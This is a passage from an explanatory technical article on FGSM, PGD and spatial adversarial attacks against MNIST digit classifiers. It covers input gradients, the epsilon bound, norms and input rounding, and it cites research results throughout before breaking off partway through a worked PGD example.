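# FGSM, PGD and spatial attacks on MNIST: how they work and when their perturbations look alike

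## MNIST digits, input gradients and the epsilon bound

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed, within a stated limit, so that a classifier mislabels it. The perturbation is the adversarial image minus the original. Researchers have tried several of the best-known attacks on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes all pixels in a single step, each in the direction that increases the classifier's error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the direction at each one. Spatial attacks shift, rotate or bend the digit instead of adding values to its pixels.

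FGSM and PGD both use input gradients and work under the same epsilon bound, so their perturbations can be nearly identical. Whether they are depends on the network, the size of epsilon, the attack settings and the image.

### Digits that are almost black and white

*The MNIST Database*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, contains 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each labelled with a digit from 0 to 9. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 grey pixels, or 784 numbers, which robustness researchers scale to run from 0 to 1 (full ink). Each digit is shrunk to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels and positioned with its centre of mass at the centre of the image, which leaves a margin of empty background around it.

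The source scans were pure black and white, and grey appeared only when the makers smoothed the strokes while shrinking them. *Spatially-sparse convolutional neural networks* (2014) reports an average of 150 non-zero pixels per digit, which leaves 634 of the 784, or 81%, at exactly 0. *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (2019) reports about 82% of pixels near 0 and 8% near 1, with the rest spread fairly evenly between 0.1 and 0.9. A typical digit therefore has around 640 background pixels, 60 solid ink pixels and 80 in between. Most of MNIST's peculiarities as a robustness test follow from this distribution.

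### The loss and the input gradient

An MNIST classifier takes an image's 784 pixel values, computes ten scores, one per digit, and converts them into probabilities p₀ to p₉ that add up to 1. The loss measures how badly these probabilities fit the true label y, and is usually the cross-entropy, L = −log p_y. If the network gives the true digit a probability of 0.99, the loss is about 0.01; at a probability of 0.01, it is about 4.6. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss over the training images, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss.

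To do that efficiently, the attacker needs the input gradient ∇ₓL, which contains 784 numbers, one for each pixel, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that pixel changes. If the number is positive, brightening the pixel raises the loss, and if it is negative, darkening the pixel does.

Backpropagation computes the whole list at once by applying the chain rule from the output back to the image. Take a small network with one hidden layer. It computes h = max(0, W₁x + b₁), then the scores s = W₂h + b₂, then the probabilities p. For cross-entropy, the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores is p − e_y, where e_y has a 1 at the true label and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying by the transpose of W₂ carries this back to the hidden layer. Hidden units that were at zero pass nothing on, so a mask m of ones and zeros deletes their entries. Multiplying by the transpose of W₁ then gives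 the result at the pixels:

∇ₓL = W₁ᵀ [ m ⊙ W₂ᵀ (p − e_y) ]

Here ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Deeper networks add more factors of the same kind. Computing the gradient takes one forward pass and one backward pass, about as much computation as training uses per image. Both m and p depend on the image, so the gradient at the original digit can differ from the gradient a short distance away. FGSM computes the gradient once, while PGD recomputes it at every step, and any disagreement between them starts with this difference.

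### What the attacker wants and what the attacker can see

An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong label, so it raises the loss for the true label. A targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label, such as 8 for an image of a 3, so it lowers the loss for that label. Targeted attacks can be much harder. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, used three ordinary networks to generate PGD perturbations and tested them on a fourth network trained to resist attack. At the best settings, 99.9% of the untargeted attacks succeeded, but only 68.5% of the targeted attacks produced the randomly chosen label. Both results required perturbation limits far looser than the customary ones.

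An attacker who has the network's weights (a white-box attack) can compute the input gradient directly by backpropagation. Without the weights, the attacker needs a substitute, and *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) used most of the available ones. A transfer attack computes its perturbation on a network the attacker does own, then tries it on the target. A score-based attack estimates the gradient from the output probabilities by slightly changing one pixel at a time, which on MNIST takes at least 785 queries per gradient. A decision-based attack uses only the final label. The same paper introduced one such attack, the Pointwise Attack, which adds black and white specks until the network errs, then restores pixels one at a time for as long as the error persists.

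Attacks lower accuracy more when they are computed with access to the network's weights. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained an MNIST network on adversarial examples made against it during training, a method called adversarial training. The network classified 98.8% of unaltered test digits correctly. PGD with full access, 100 steps and 20 restarts reduced accuracy to 89.3%. When the same attack was computed on an independently trained copy of the network, accuracy was 95.7%.

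### Measuring the size of a perturbation

Researchers limit the attacker by bounding the size of the perturbation δ, which they measure with norms. The change at pixel i is δᵢ.

- The max norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest absolute change at any single pixel.
- The Euclidean norm, ‖δ‖₂, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, the ordinary length of a vector.
- The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes, and the L0 "norm" counts how many pixels changed at all.

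The versions of FGSM and PGD that matter for MNIST keep the perturbation δ within a max-norm limit, ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. Each pixel can change by at most ε, and all of them can change by that much at once. The images within this limit form the max-norm ball, which is a 784-dimensional cube with sides of length 2ε, centred on the original digit. At the corners of the cube, every pixel differs from the original by exactly ε.

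The max norm does not measure how many pixels changed. At ε = 0.3, changing one pixel by the full amount gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 0.3, while changing all 784 pixels by that amount gives a length of √(784 × 0.3²) = 0.3 × 28 = 8.4. The second perturbation is 28 times as long as the first, but both have a max norm of 0.3. At ε = 0.25, the greatest possible length is 7. A perturbation of Euclidean length 1.5, spread evenly over the image, changes each pixel by only about 0.05.

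Perturbations are usually shorter than the ε bound allows, partly because clipping to the valid pixel range keeps black pixels from getting darker. In Sharma and Chen's targeted attacks, successful PGD perturbations at ε = 0.6 had an average Euclidean length of 8.9, while the bound alone would have allowed 16.8.

### Where 0.25 and 0.3 come from, and why 0.5 is the end

On colour photographs, ε is usually a few steps out of 255, while on MNIST it is a quarter or more of the whole brightness range. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used ε = 0.25 in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and argued in a footnote that MNIST pixels essentially record ink or no ink. A classifier should therefore tolerate changes of 0.25 up or down, a range of width 0.5, and people read such images without difficulty. Mądry and colleagues raised ε to 0.3 for both training and testing, and then set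 the same limit in a public challenge to attack their network. Later papers have mostly kept 0.3.

Sharma and Chen repeated the adversarial training at bounds from 0.1 to 1.0 and concluded that 0.3 was the largest workable value. The network kept 91.1% accuracy under attack at 0.3, but at 0.4 it scored 11.35% on attacked and unaltered digits alike. That is exactly the share of 1s in the test set, so the network was evidently answering "1" to everything. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020) showed that the initial weights were what had prevented training at larger bounds. When they started from the weights of a network already trained at 0.3, they reached 90% accuracy under attack at 0.4.

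Every pixel value lies between 0 and 1, so none is more than 0.5 away from mid-grey. Once ε reaches 0.5, the uniformly grey image therefore lies in the max-norm ball of every digit in the dataset. A classifier must give that image a single label, which can be right for only one of the ten classes. No classifier can then guarantee more than about 11% accuracy on the test set, because the most common digit makes up only that share of it.

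Reported accuracies above that level mean the attack was weak. Mądry and colleagues cite an earlier paper that claimed 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 but tested only with FGSM. Shaeiri and colleagues had the same problem with their own network trained at ε = 0.5. It seemed to keep 80% accuracy under the PGD settings used in training, but accuracy fell to 30% with 1,000 smaller steps, and to between 14% and 20% when PGD followed the actual gradient instead of its sign.

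The same authors proved that the limit is sharp in an idealised case with two classes and pixels that are only 0 or 1. The best robust classifier in that case first rounds every pixel to the nearer of the two values. For any ε below 0.5, rounding removes the perturbation completely, so the error rate doesn't change. At 0.5 and above, accuracy is 50%. The choice between 0.25 and 0.3 therefore makes no difference in this model. It makes some difference on real MNIST only because each digit has about 80 grey pixels.

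### Does the bound track what people see?

ε is meant to keep the digit recognisable, so that a wrong answer is clearly the network's error. Mądry and colleagues want the set of allowed perturbations to capture perceptual similarity, and they list better notions of it as future work.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues tested the assumption in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) by trying to change what humans see while staying inside the ball. Their program searches the training images of other classes for the closest match to a digit, allowing small rotations and shifts. It then changes the digit's pixels towards that match as far as ε permits. One author also altered 50 digits by hand in a pixel editor that enforced the bound. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and untouched digits. A label counted as changed if at least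 70% of them agreed on a new one.

At ε = 0.3, the program changed the human label for 21% of the digits, and the hand edits did so for 26%. At 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%. The labellers hardly ever disagreed on untouched digits, so carelessness does not explain the result. These rates show that a change within 0.3 can alter which digit people see. They do not describe what FGSM or PGD does to a typical digit, because the edits were deliberate attempts to find the worst case, and fifty hand-edited images is a small sample.

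A robustness proof can therefore be correct even if the network mislabels perturbed images. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network whose designers had proved at least 87% accuracy on the test set for every perturbation up to 0.4. At that bound, the network agreed with human labellers on 63% of the program's images and 12% of the handmade ones. The proof shows that the network's answer stays the same throughout the ball, including the parts where the right answer changes.

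The bound also excludes changes that people barely notice. Sharma and Chen used an attack called EAD, which penalises the L1 norm together with the squared Euclidean length and so concentrates its changes in few pixels. At one setting, its successful untargeted examples had an average max norm of 0.8, far outside the challenge's limit, but an average Euclidean length of 2.6, compared with 13.3 for PGD at ε = 0.8. Sharma and Chen judged the EAD digits much cleaner side by side, though they did this by eye, without a panel of labellers. At this setting, EAD fooled the network on only 40% of images.

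A better distance formula is unlikely to solve this. Tramèr and colleagues point out that if a distance always placed images of the same digit closer together than images of different digits, one could label any image by its nearest neighbour. Finding such a distance is therefore as hard as building a perfect classifier. The max norm is a convention for comparing attacks, and two perturbations with the same max norm can look very different.

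### The same network under other norms

Mądry and colleagues trained their network against max-norm perturbations only. Schott and colleagues attacked the published version with many methods under three norms and recorded the smallest perturbation that any method found for each test image. They did the same for a standard network and for one that rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 before classifying. The table shows their results, and a higher number always means a more robust network.

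| Measure | Standard network | Network with rounded inputs | Mądry and colleagues' network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median max norm needed | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Accuracy at max norm 0.3 | 0% | 64% | 88% |
| Median Euclidean length needed | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Accuracy at Euclidean length 1.5 | 8% | 3% | 35% |
| Median number of pixels needed | 9 | 11 | 4 |
| Accuracy with 12 pixels changed | 19% | 38% | 0% |

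Adversarial training works very well against attacks bounded in the max norm. Under the Euclidean norm, the adversarially trained network is only modestly more robust than a standard one. It is the most fragile of the three networks when the attacker may change a few pixels by any amount, and changing four pixels is enough to make it misclassify half the test images.

Using PGD, which relies on gradients, Mądry and colleagues reported that their network also resisted Euclidean perturbations well, even at length 4.5. In tests by Schott and colleagues, an iterative gradient attack likewise needed a median perturbation length of 4.8, but the Boundary Attack, which uses only the final label, needed 1.4. This is an example of gradient masking, where the network's gradients mislead the attack even though adversarial examples exist close by.

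In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019), the network trained against max-norm attacks reached a lower training loss on gradient-based L1 and Euclidean attacks than networks trained against those attacks, although only the latter networks' robustness appeared genuine. The paper reports no sign of gradient masking against max-norm PGD, which is reassuring for comparisons of FGSM with PGD, since both work in that norm. Training for several norms together does not reliably prevent masking. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) describes MNIST networks trained this way that resisted gradient attacks reasonably well but could still fall to the Pointwise and Boundary attacks.

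### How much of the robustness is just rounding?

The middle column of the table comes from rounding each pixel to 0 or 1 at a threshold of 0.5, which needs no adversarial training. A perturbation of size ε can then change a rounded pixel only if its original value was within ε of 0.5. At ε = 0.3, the attacker can change only pixels between 0.2 and 0.8, which is roughly 60 of the 784 if grey values are spread evenly, and has no effect on the other 720 or so.

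*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports that a standard convolutional network with rounded inputs is about as robust as the network by Mądry and colleagues, and suggests that the near-binary data allow a simple "closed-form" solution. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) finds that adding only a thresholding layer gives nearly state-of-the-art robustness at ε = 0.1.

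In the measurements by Schott and colleagues, rounding trails the adversarially trained network by 24 percentage points at 0.3, although the medians are equal. The adversarially trained network's accuracy falls steeply just past the bound it trained on, from 88% at 0.3 to 50% at 0.34. Calling rounding "almost as good" is fair for small bounds and for the median, but too generous at 0.3, the value usually reported.

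Adversarial training seems to teach a network something like rounding. Mądry and colleagues found that their network's first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter computes max(0, αx − β), which ignores any pixel below a threshold. They then built this and other learned features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, and PGD fooled it on every test image. Plain rounding is more successful, probably because it discards changes both below and above its threshold, whereas these filters suppress only the changes below and pass on those above.

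Rounding can erase the difference between two digits, and accuracy under attack does not measure this loss. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) show two images that a person reads as different digits but that become identical after thresholding at 0.5, so a network with rounded inputs must give both the same label. Jacobsen and colleagues consider MNIST typically a poor dataset for studying adversarial examples because its features are nearly binary and its classes well separated, but they used it because it was the only dataset on which anyone considered max-norm robustness close to solved.

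### MNIST in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use MNIST for quick robustness checks on unusual kinds of networks. In *Epistemic Deep Learning*, Manchingal (2025) ran FGSM on it to compare the confidence of an ordinary convolutional network with that of one designed to express uncertainty by assigning belief to sets of classes. The perturbations went up to ε = 0.05, a sixth of the customary bound.

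*Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks* (2026) uses MNIST, whose pixels are nearly binary, to study networks that look up stored bit patterns instead of multiplying by weights. These networks must first convert each pixel into bits, so a small change that moves a pixel across a threshold flips a bit. The experiments first apply random perturbations, then vary the encoding while holding the rest of the model fixed, and finally test whether an attacker can exploit the thresholds through repeated queries or by transferring attacks from a substitute network.

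## The fast gradient sign method

Early adversarial examples for MNIST networks took a separate optimisation for every image. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change that produced a chosen wrong label, and reran the search with different trade-offs between the size of the change and the loss. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the search with a formula that needs only one input gradient:

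δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL)

FGSM brightens each pixel by ε if its gradient entry is positive and darkens it by ε if the entry is negative. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM was designed to be fast rather than to find the smallest perturbation that works.

### Deriving the step

Write g for the input gradient ∇ₓL. Close to the original image x, the loss is approximately linear:

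L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g₇₈₄δ₇₈₄

FGSM assumes this approximation holds throughout the max-norm ball and picks the δ that maximizes the sum, subject to every |δᵢ| being at most ε.

Each term involves only one pixel, and the bound applies to each pixel separately, so the attacker can maximise the terms one at a time. The product gᵢδᵢ is largest at δᵢ = ε when gᵢ is positive and at δᵢ = −ε when gᵢ is negative. Either way it adds ε|gᵢ| to the loss. The total gain is

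ε (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g₇₈₄|) = ε‖g‖₁,

or ε times the L1 norm of the gradient. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019), in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, call this property separability. The ball has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, and separability lets FGSM pick the best one for the linear approximation without any search.

A Euclidean bound limits the combined size of the changes to all pixels, so a large change at one pixel leaves less room for changes at the others. The best perturbation therefore changes pixels more where the gradient is larger. *On the human-recognizability phenomenon of adversarially trained deep image classifiers* (2021) derives both cases from the same maximisation. Under the Euclidean bound, the solution is the gradient itself, rescaled to length ε, and the gain is ε‖g‖₂.

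When the loss isn't linear, the sign step may not reach the highest loss in the ball. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) proves that the gap is of order ε², so halving a small ε cuts it to about a quarter. This guarantees little at a fixed ε of 0.25 or 0.3, where the size of the gap depends on how nearly linear the particular network is around the particular digit.

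### A four-pixel example

The table uses a four-pixel image, (0, 1, 0.5, 0.5), with a gradient of (0.8, −0.1, 0.05, −0.4) and ε = 0.3. Its last column shows a step along the raw gradient, scaled to the FGSM step's Euclidean length of 0.6.

| Pixel | Original value | Gradient | FGSM change | Linear gain from FGSM | Raw-gradient change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | +0.3 | 0.240 | +0.533 |
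| 2 | 1 | −0.1 | −0.3 | 0.030 | −0.067 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.05 | +0.3 | 0.015 | +0.033 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.3 | 0.120 | −0.266 |

FGSM produces the image (0.3, 0.7, 0.8, 0.2) and a linear gain of 0.405. The raw-gradient step would gain more, about 0.54, but it leaves the max-norm ball because it moves the first pixel by 0.53. Shrinking the whole step until the first pixel moves by 0.3 brings it back inside the ball but reduces the gain to about 0.30. The sign step gains more within the ball because it moves every pixel by the full 0.3.

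### What the sign discards

The third pixel's gradient is a sixteenth of the first's and contributes only 4% of the gain, yet FGSM changes both pixels by 0.3. If the third pixel's gradient were −0.05 instead of 0.05, its change would flip from +0.3 to −0.3, and the total gain would still be 0.405. A tiny difference in the gradient can therefore change the perturbation a lot while barely affecting the attack.

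Taking the sign turns the perturbation away from the gradient, and *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* (2021) expresses the resulting loss of information as the angle between them. The linear gain is the product of their lengths and the cosine of that angle. In the four-pixel example, the cosine is 0.75, which is the ratio of the two gains, 0.405 and 0.54.

On real digits, most of FGSM's effect comes from the pixels with the largest gradients. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly attacked a standard MNIST network at ε = 0.3 with a version of FGSM that kept the correct sign only at those pixels and chose the other signs at random. When they kept the correct sign at 30% of the pixels (about 235), the network still misclassified around 70% of the digits it had labelled correctly before the attack.

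Some of the weak pixels carry no information about digits. If a fully connected network is trained on raw pixel values without weight decay (a penalty that shrinks the weights), training never changes the weights attached to a corner pixel that is 0 in every training image, so they keep their random starting values. The input gradient at that pixel still has a sign, which depends partly on those random values, and FGSM gives the pixel the same step size as one in the middle of a stroke.

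Ignoring magnitudes also has an advantage when the network is confident. When its probability for the true digit rises from 0.99 to 0.9999, the gradient typically shrinks about a hundredfold, because the factor p − e_y shrinks. A fixed multiple of the raw gradient would then barely change the image, but the FGSM perturbation stays the same as long as the gradient's signs don't change.

### Zero gradients, clipping and targets

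If a gradient entry is exactly 0, changing that pixel does not affect the linear approximation. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) sets sign(0) = 0, which leaves the pixel unchanged. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly use only +1 and −1, arguing that the gradients of neural networks are rarely sparse. That may not hold for the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, whose first layer filters out every pixel value below a threshold. Its gradient should be exactly 0 over the black background, so the convention determines whether hundreds of pixels change by ε or stay the same.

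The 2014 formula also does not keep pixels between 0 and 1. Inkawhich (2018), in *Adversarial Example Generation*, a tutorial for the PyTorch library, clips the perturbed image to that range. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016) describes clipping as optional in CleverHans, a library of reference attacks. Its formula omits the sign function, apparently by mistake, since without it ε no longer limits the change at each pixel.

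Clipped FGSM is still the best attack on the linear approximation when pixels must also stay in the valid range. The two limits together leave each pixel a shorter interval of allowed changes, and clipped FGSM picks the end of that interval in the gradient's direction, which is the best choice for the linear approximation. In the four-pixel example nothing needs clipping, because the black pixel gets brighter and the white one darker. If the first gradient entry were −0.8, the black pixel could not get any darker, so it would stay unchanged and the gain would fall from 0.405 to 0.165.

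MNIST digits have around 640 black pixels, so clipping often cancels a pixel's change. If the signs split evenly between brightening and darkening, about 320 background pixels and 30 solid ink pixels stay unchanged, and the perturbation at ε = 0.25 has a Euclidean length of roughly 5.2 instead of 7.

Code can also apply ε in the wrong units. Many MNIST programs subtract a mean of 0.1307 from each pixel and divide by 0.3081 before the image reaches the network. Rescaling by a positive number doesn't change the sign of any gradient component, so Inkawhich can take the gradient on the rescaled image and apply the step to the original one. A step of 0.3 applied to the rescaled pixels instead is an ε of only about 0.09 on the original scale.

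For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the wanted label t and subtracts the step:

δ = −ε · sign(∇ₓLₜ)

How much the targeted step differs from the untargeted one depends on the target. The untargeted attack lowers the true digit's score and raises the others in proportion to their current probabilities, while the targeted attack raises the target's score and lowers the others, also in proportion to their probabilities. With two classes, the perturbations are identical. With ten, they are nearly identical if the target is clearly the second most likely class, such as 8 for a 3 that looks a little like an 8. An unlikely target such as 1 can produce a quite different perturbation.

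### Why small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues derived FGSM from an argument about linear models. Digital images often store 8 bits per pixel, which discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range. A classifier should output the same class when every pixel changes by less than that. But a linear unit computes the weighted sum wᵀx, and a perturbation δ changes the sum by wᵀδ. With δ = ε · sign(w), the change is εmn, where n is the number of pixels and m is the average absolute value of the weights.

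The max norm stays at ε, while the change in the sum grows with n. If the average weight is 0.02, a change of 0.01 per pixel moves the sum by 0.0002 for one pixel and by about 0.16 for 784. An image with a million pixels would move it by 200. With enough pixels, changes too small to notice can add up to a large change in the output, so adversarial examples don't require the extreme nonlinearity that people had blamed for them. Goodfellow and colleagues conjectured that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same attack to work on them, partly because linear behaviour makes networks easier to train.

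This overstates the effect of image size. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) point out in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that the size of a network's initial weights is usually set in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs to a unit. The gain then grows with √n, so an image with four times as many pixels is twice as vulnerable, not four times. They prove this for most common architectures before training. In their experiments, the growth persists after ordinary training and after training on PGD examples, but strong regularisation (penalties that keep the gradients small) weakens and eventually removes it.

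A more basic objection is that adversarial changes can be easy to see even when the classifier is linear and the image has many pixels. KDnuggets' *Adversarial Examples, Explained* (2018) illustrates this with a linear classifier that separates MNIST 2s from 3s. The changes are barely visible and hard to interpret when regularisation is weak, but under strong regularisation they are obvious and amount to the difference between the average 2 and the average 3. The article concludes that such classifiers are vulnerable mainly because they overfit, which tilts their decision boundary so that it lies close to the data.

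Both sides can be partly right, because εmn correctly gives the damage for given weights, and regularisation changes the weights. On MNIST, though, "tiny" understates the size of the perturbations. A change of 0.25 is about 64 grey levels out of 255, and Inkawhich finds the perturbations noticeable from ε = 0.15 and quite evident at 0.3.

### The MNIST results

Goodfellow and colleagues first tested a case in which FGSM is exact. Logistic regression, trained to tell 3s from 7s, computes wᵀx + b and answers according to its sign. The loss is not linear in the image, but it depends only on this linear score and always rises as the score moves towards the wrong answer. FGSM moves the score as far as the max-norm ball allows, so its perturbation is the worst one in the ball. Every 3 gets the same perturbation, and every 7 gets its negative. At ε = 0.25, the attack raised the error rate from 1.6%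 to 99%. The perturbation is an image of the signs of the weights, and Goodfellow and colleagues remark that a person would not readily connect it with the difference between a 3 and a 7.

They used the same ε on several ten-digit classifiers.

| Classifier | Error under FGSM | Average confidence in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | 89.4% | 97.6% |
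| Twelve maxout networks averaged | 91.1% | not given |
| Radial basis function network | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Maxout network trained on FGSM examples | 17.9% | 81.4% |

Softmax regression extends logistic regression to ten classes and has no hidden layer. FGSM is no longer guaranteed to find the corner with the highest loss, because the loss now depends on the scores of nine wrong digits instead of one wrong class. But the loss is convex in the image, so without clipping it rises by at least the linear gain ε‖g‖₁, which makes an error rate near 100% unsurprising.

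The maxout network is the more interesting test because it is nonlinear as a whole, with each hidden unit outputting the largest of several linear functions. One step still fooled it on nine digits out of ten, and it was more confident in its mistakes than the linear model was. This supports the conjecture about linearity, although a step can cause many errors without being close to the best available. The radial basis function network, whose units respond only near stored patterns, was wrong more than half the time but had almost no confidence in its mistakes. Training the maxout network on FGSM examples cut its error to 17.9% against the same single-step attack.

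Error rates under FGSM vary widely even between similar networks. Inkawhich's small convolutional network classifies 98.73% of unaltered test digits correctly, and the one in *Evasion Attacks* (2026) classifies 98.63% correctly. Under FGSM, their accuracies fall to 90.6% and 84.6% at ε = 0.1, to 55.8% and 27.9% at 0.2, and to 16.5% and 1.7% at 0.3. Accuracy on clean digits is evidently a poor guide to how well a network withstands FGSM.

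### Random noise of the same size

Suppose the attacker changes every pixel by ε but chooses each sign by coin toss. The perturbation has the same max norm and Euclidean length as FGSM's. Each product gᵢδᵢ is as likely to be negative as positive, so the average gain is zero. The typical size of the gain, measured by its standard deviation, is ε‖g‖₂.

Random signs do fairly well when there are few pixels. In the four-pixel example, they typically change the loss by 0.27, compared with 0.405 for FGSM. With 784 pixels of equal gradient, say 0.01 each, and ε = 0.25, FGSM raises the loss by 1.96, while random signs typically change it by 0.07, which is smaller by a factor of √784 = 28. Half the time, random signs lower the loss.

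*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) derives the ratio for linear classifiers and noise drawn uniformly from the max-norm ball. Up to a constant, the noise must be ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ times as large as the worst-case perturbation to change the label. This factor is about 0.8√n for randomly chosen weights, or 22 on MNIST. It is 1 for a classifier that uses only one pixel, so noise does nearly as well as FGSM there. The paper tests the theory on 1,000 images with a linear classifier that separates digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Its fitted formula implies that noise must be about 11 times the worst-case size for 1.5% of random perturbations to change the label.

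Szegedy and colleagues had already measured the gap on MNIST networks, using their own slower attack. Adversarial changes with a root-mean-square size of 0.06 to 0.09 per pixel made three networks with hidden layers misclassify every training digit. Gaussian noise of size 0.3 produced error rates of 3% to 5%. Noise of size 1 made the digits hardly readable, but about half of the classifications were still correct.

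Training on noisy images also does little to protect a network against FGSM. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on digits with either +0.25 or −0.25 added at random to each pixel, and FGSM fooled it 86.2% of the time, compared with 89.4% for the network trained without noise. When the noise was drawn uniformly between −0.25 and 0.25, FGSM fooled the network 90.4% of the time.

However, noise can become an effective attack with little information. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) considers an attacker who can choose the worst perturbation only from combinations of m random independent directions. Against a linear classifier with n inputs, this perturbation must be about √(n/m) times as long as the worst-case one, measured by the Euclidean norm. For MNIST's 784 pixels, using eight directions instead of one reduces that factor from 28 to about 10. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly used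 a similar idea in SignHunter, a program that has no access to gradients. It starts with a guess at the gradient's signs, flips them in large blocks, and keeps each flip that raises the loss. It fooled a standard MNIST network on all 1,000 test images, after trying an average of 12 sign patterns per image.

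## Projected gradient descent

FGSM uses only the gradient at the original digit, so if the gradient changes along the step, some pixels move in the wrong direction. PGD can correct this because it takes smaller steps and computes a new gradient after each one.

### The algorithm, line by line

Call the original digit x, its true label y, the size of one step α and the number of steps K. The max-norm version of PGD then works as follows:

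1. Add a random number between −ε and ε to each pixel of x, and clip the result to the range from 0 to 1. This is the starting image x₀.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current image, g = ∇ₓL(xₜ, y).
3. Move each pixel by α in the direction of its gradient's sign: z = xₜ + α · sign(g).
4. Project z onto the max-norm ball: wherever a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, cut the change back to +ε or −ε.
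5. Clip every pixel to the range from 0 to 1. The result is xₜ₊₁.
6. Repeat lines 2 to 5 until K steps are complete. The perturbation is x_K − x.

Projecting a point means moving it to the nearest point in the allowed set. This takes little computation here because the ball is a cube, so each pixel can be clipped separately. Lines 4 and 5 can come in either order. Under a Euclidean bound, the projection scales down the whole perturbation when its length exceeds the bound. The method is called descent because increasing the loss is the same as decreasing its negative.

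PGD with a single step of size ε and no random start is the same as FGSM. Each step needs its own gradient, so 40 steps require about 40 times as much computation as FGSM. Evaluators often run the attack from several random starts and count a digit as misclassified if any run succeeds.

Standard implementations also keep going after the network first misclassifies the image. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* that three widely used attack libraries don't check for success between steps. On an undefended network for photographs, the attack needed no more than three steps for half the images. The final perturbation can therefore result from many more steps than the attack needed.

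### Repeated FGSM

PGD developed from the simpler "basic iterative method" in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016). This method starts from the original image and applies FGSM repeatedly with a small step, clipping the result after each one. On a pixel scale of 0 to 255, they changed each pixel by 1 per step. They used the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε steps, which was enough to reach the edge of the ball without making the experiments too slow.

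They compared it with FGSM on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet. The iterative method fooled the network more often than FGSM when ε was below 48, but raising ε further did not improve it. At large ε, FGSM destroyed the image content for human viewers too, while the iterative method's perturbations were finer.

Mądry and colleagues used the same update but started at a random point in the ball and restarted from other random points. *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks using Convolutional Auto-Encoders* (Mandal, 2023) distinguishes PGD from the basic iterative method by its random start and restarts, but Doldo and colleagues start at the original image and still call the attack PGD. The starting point affects any comparison with FGSM, because without a random start, PGD's first step has the same direction as FGSM's only step.

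### How far the steps can reach

On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of 0.01 at ε = 0.3, so a pixel could move 0.4 in total. A pixel that starts at its original value needs 30 steps in one direction to reach the bound. The other 10 steps let it take five in the wrong direction, undo them with five more, and still reach the bound.

With a random start, a pixel can have farther to travel. A mid-grey pixel may start at −0.3 when the gradient pushes it toward +0.3, a distance of 0.6. Because each pixel can move at most 0.4 in total, a third of mid-grey pixels stop short of the bound even if their gradients never change sign. Most MNIST pixels avoid this problem because they are black and can only take values from 0 to 0.3, a range they can always cross with 0.4 of movement.

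In a later version of their paper, Mądry and colleagues tested a range of bounds ε using 100 steps of size 2.5ε/100. At ε = 0.3, each step is 0.0075 and the total is 0.75, which is enough to reach the boundary from any starting point and still move along it. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (Goodwin, Brown and Helus, 2020) used the same rule, with a step size of α = 2.5ε/K for K steps, which was the default in the software library from Mądry's group.

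### The four-pixel example with an interaction

In the earlier four-pixel example, the loss was exactly linear, so FGSM was the best possible attack. Now let pixels 1 and 3 interact, by adding −0.4δ₁δ₃ to the change in the loss:

ΔL = 0.8δ₁ − 0.1δ₂ + 0.05δ₃ − 0.4δ₄ − 0.4δ₁δ₃

The gradient at the original image is the same as before, so FGSM still produces (0.3, −0.3, 0.3, −0.3). Its gain falls from 0.405 to 0.369 because raising pixels 1 and 3 together now subtracts 0.036 from it.

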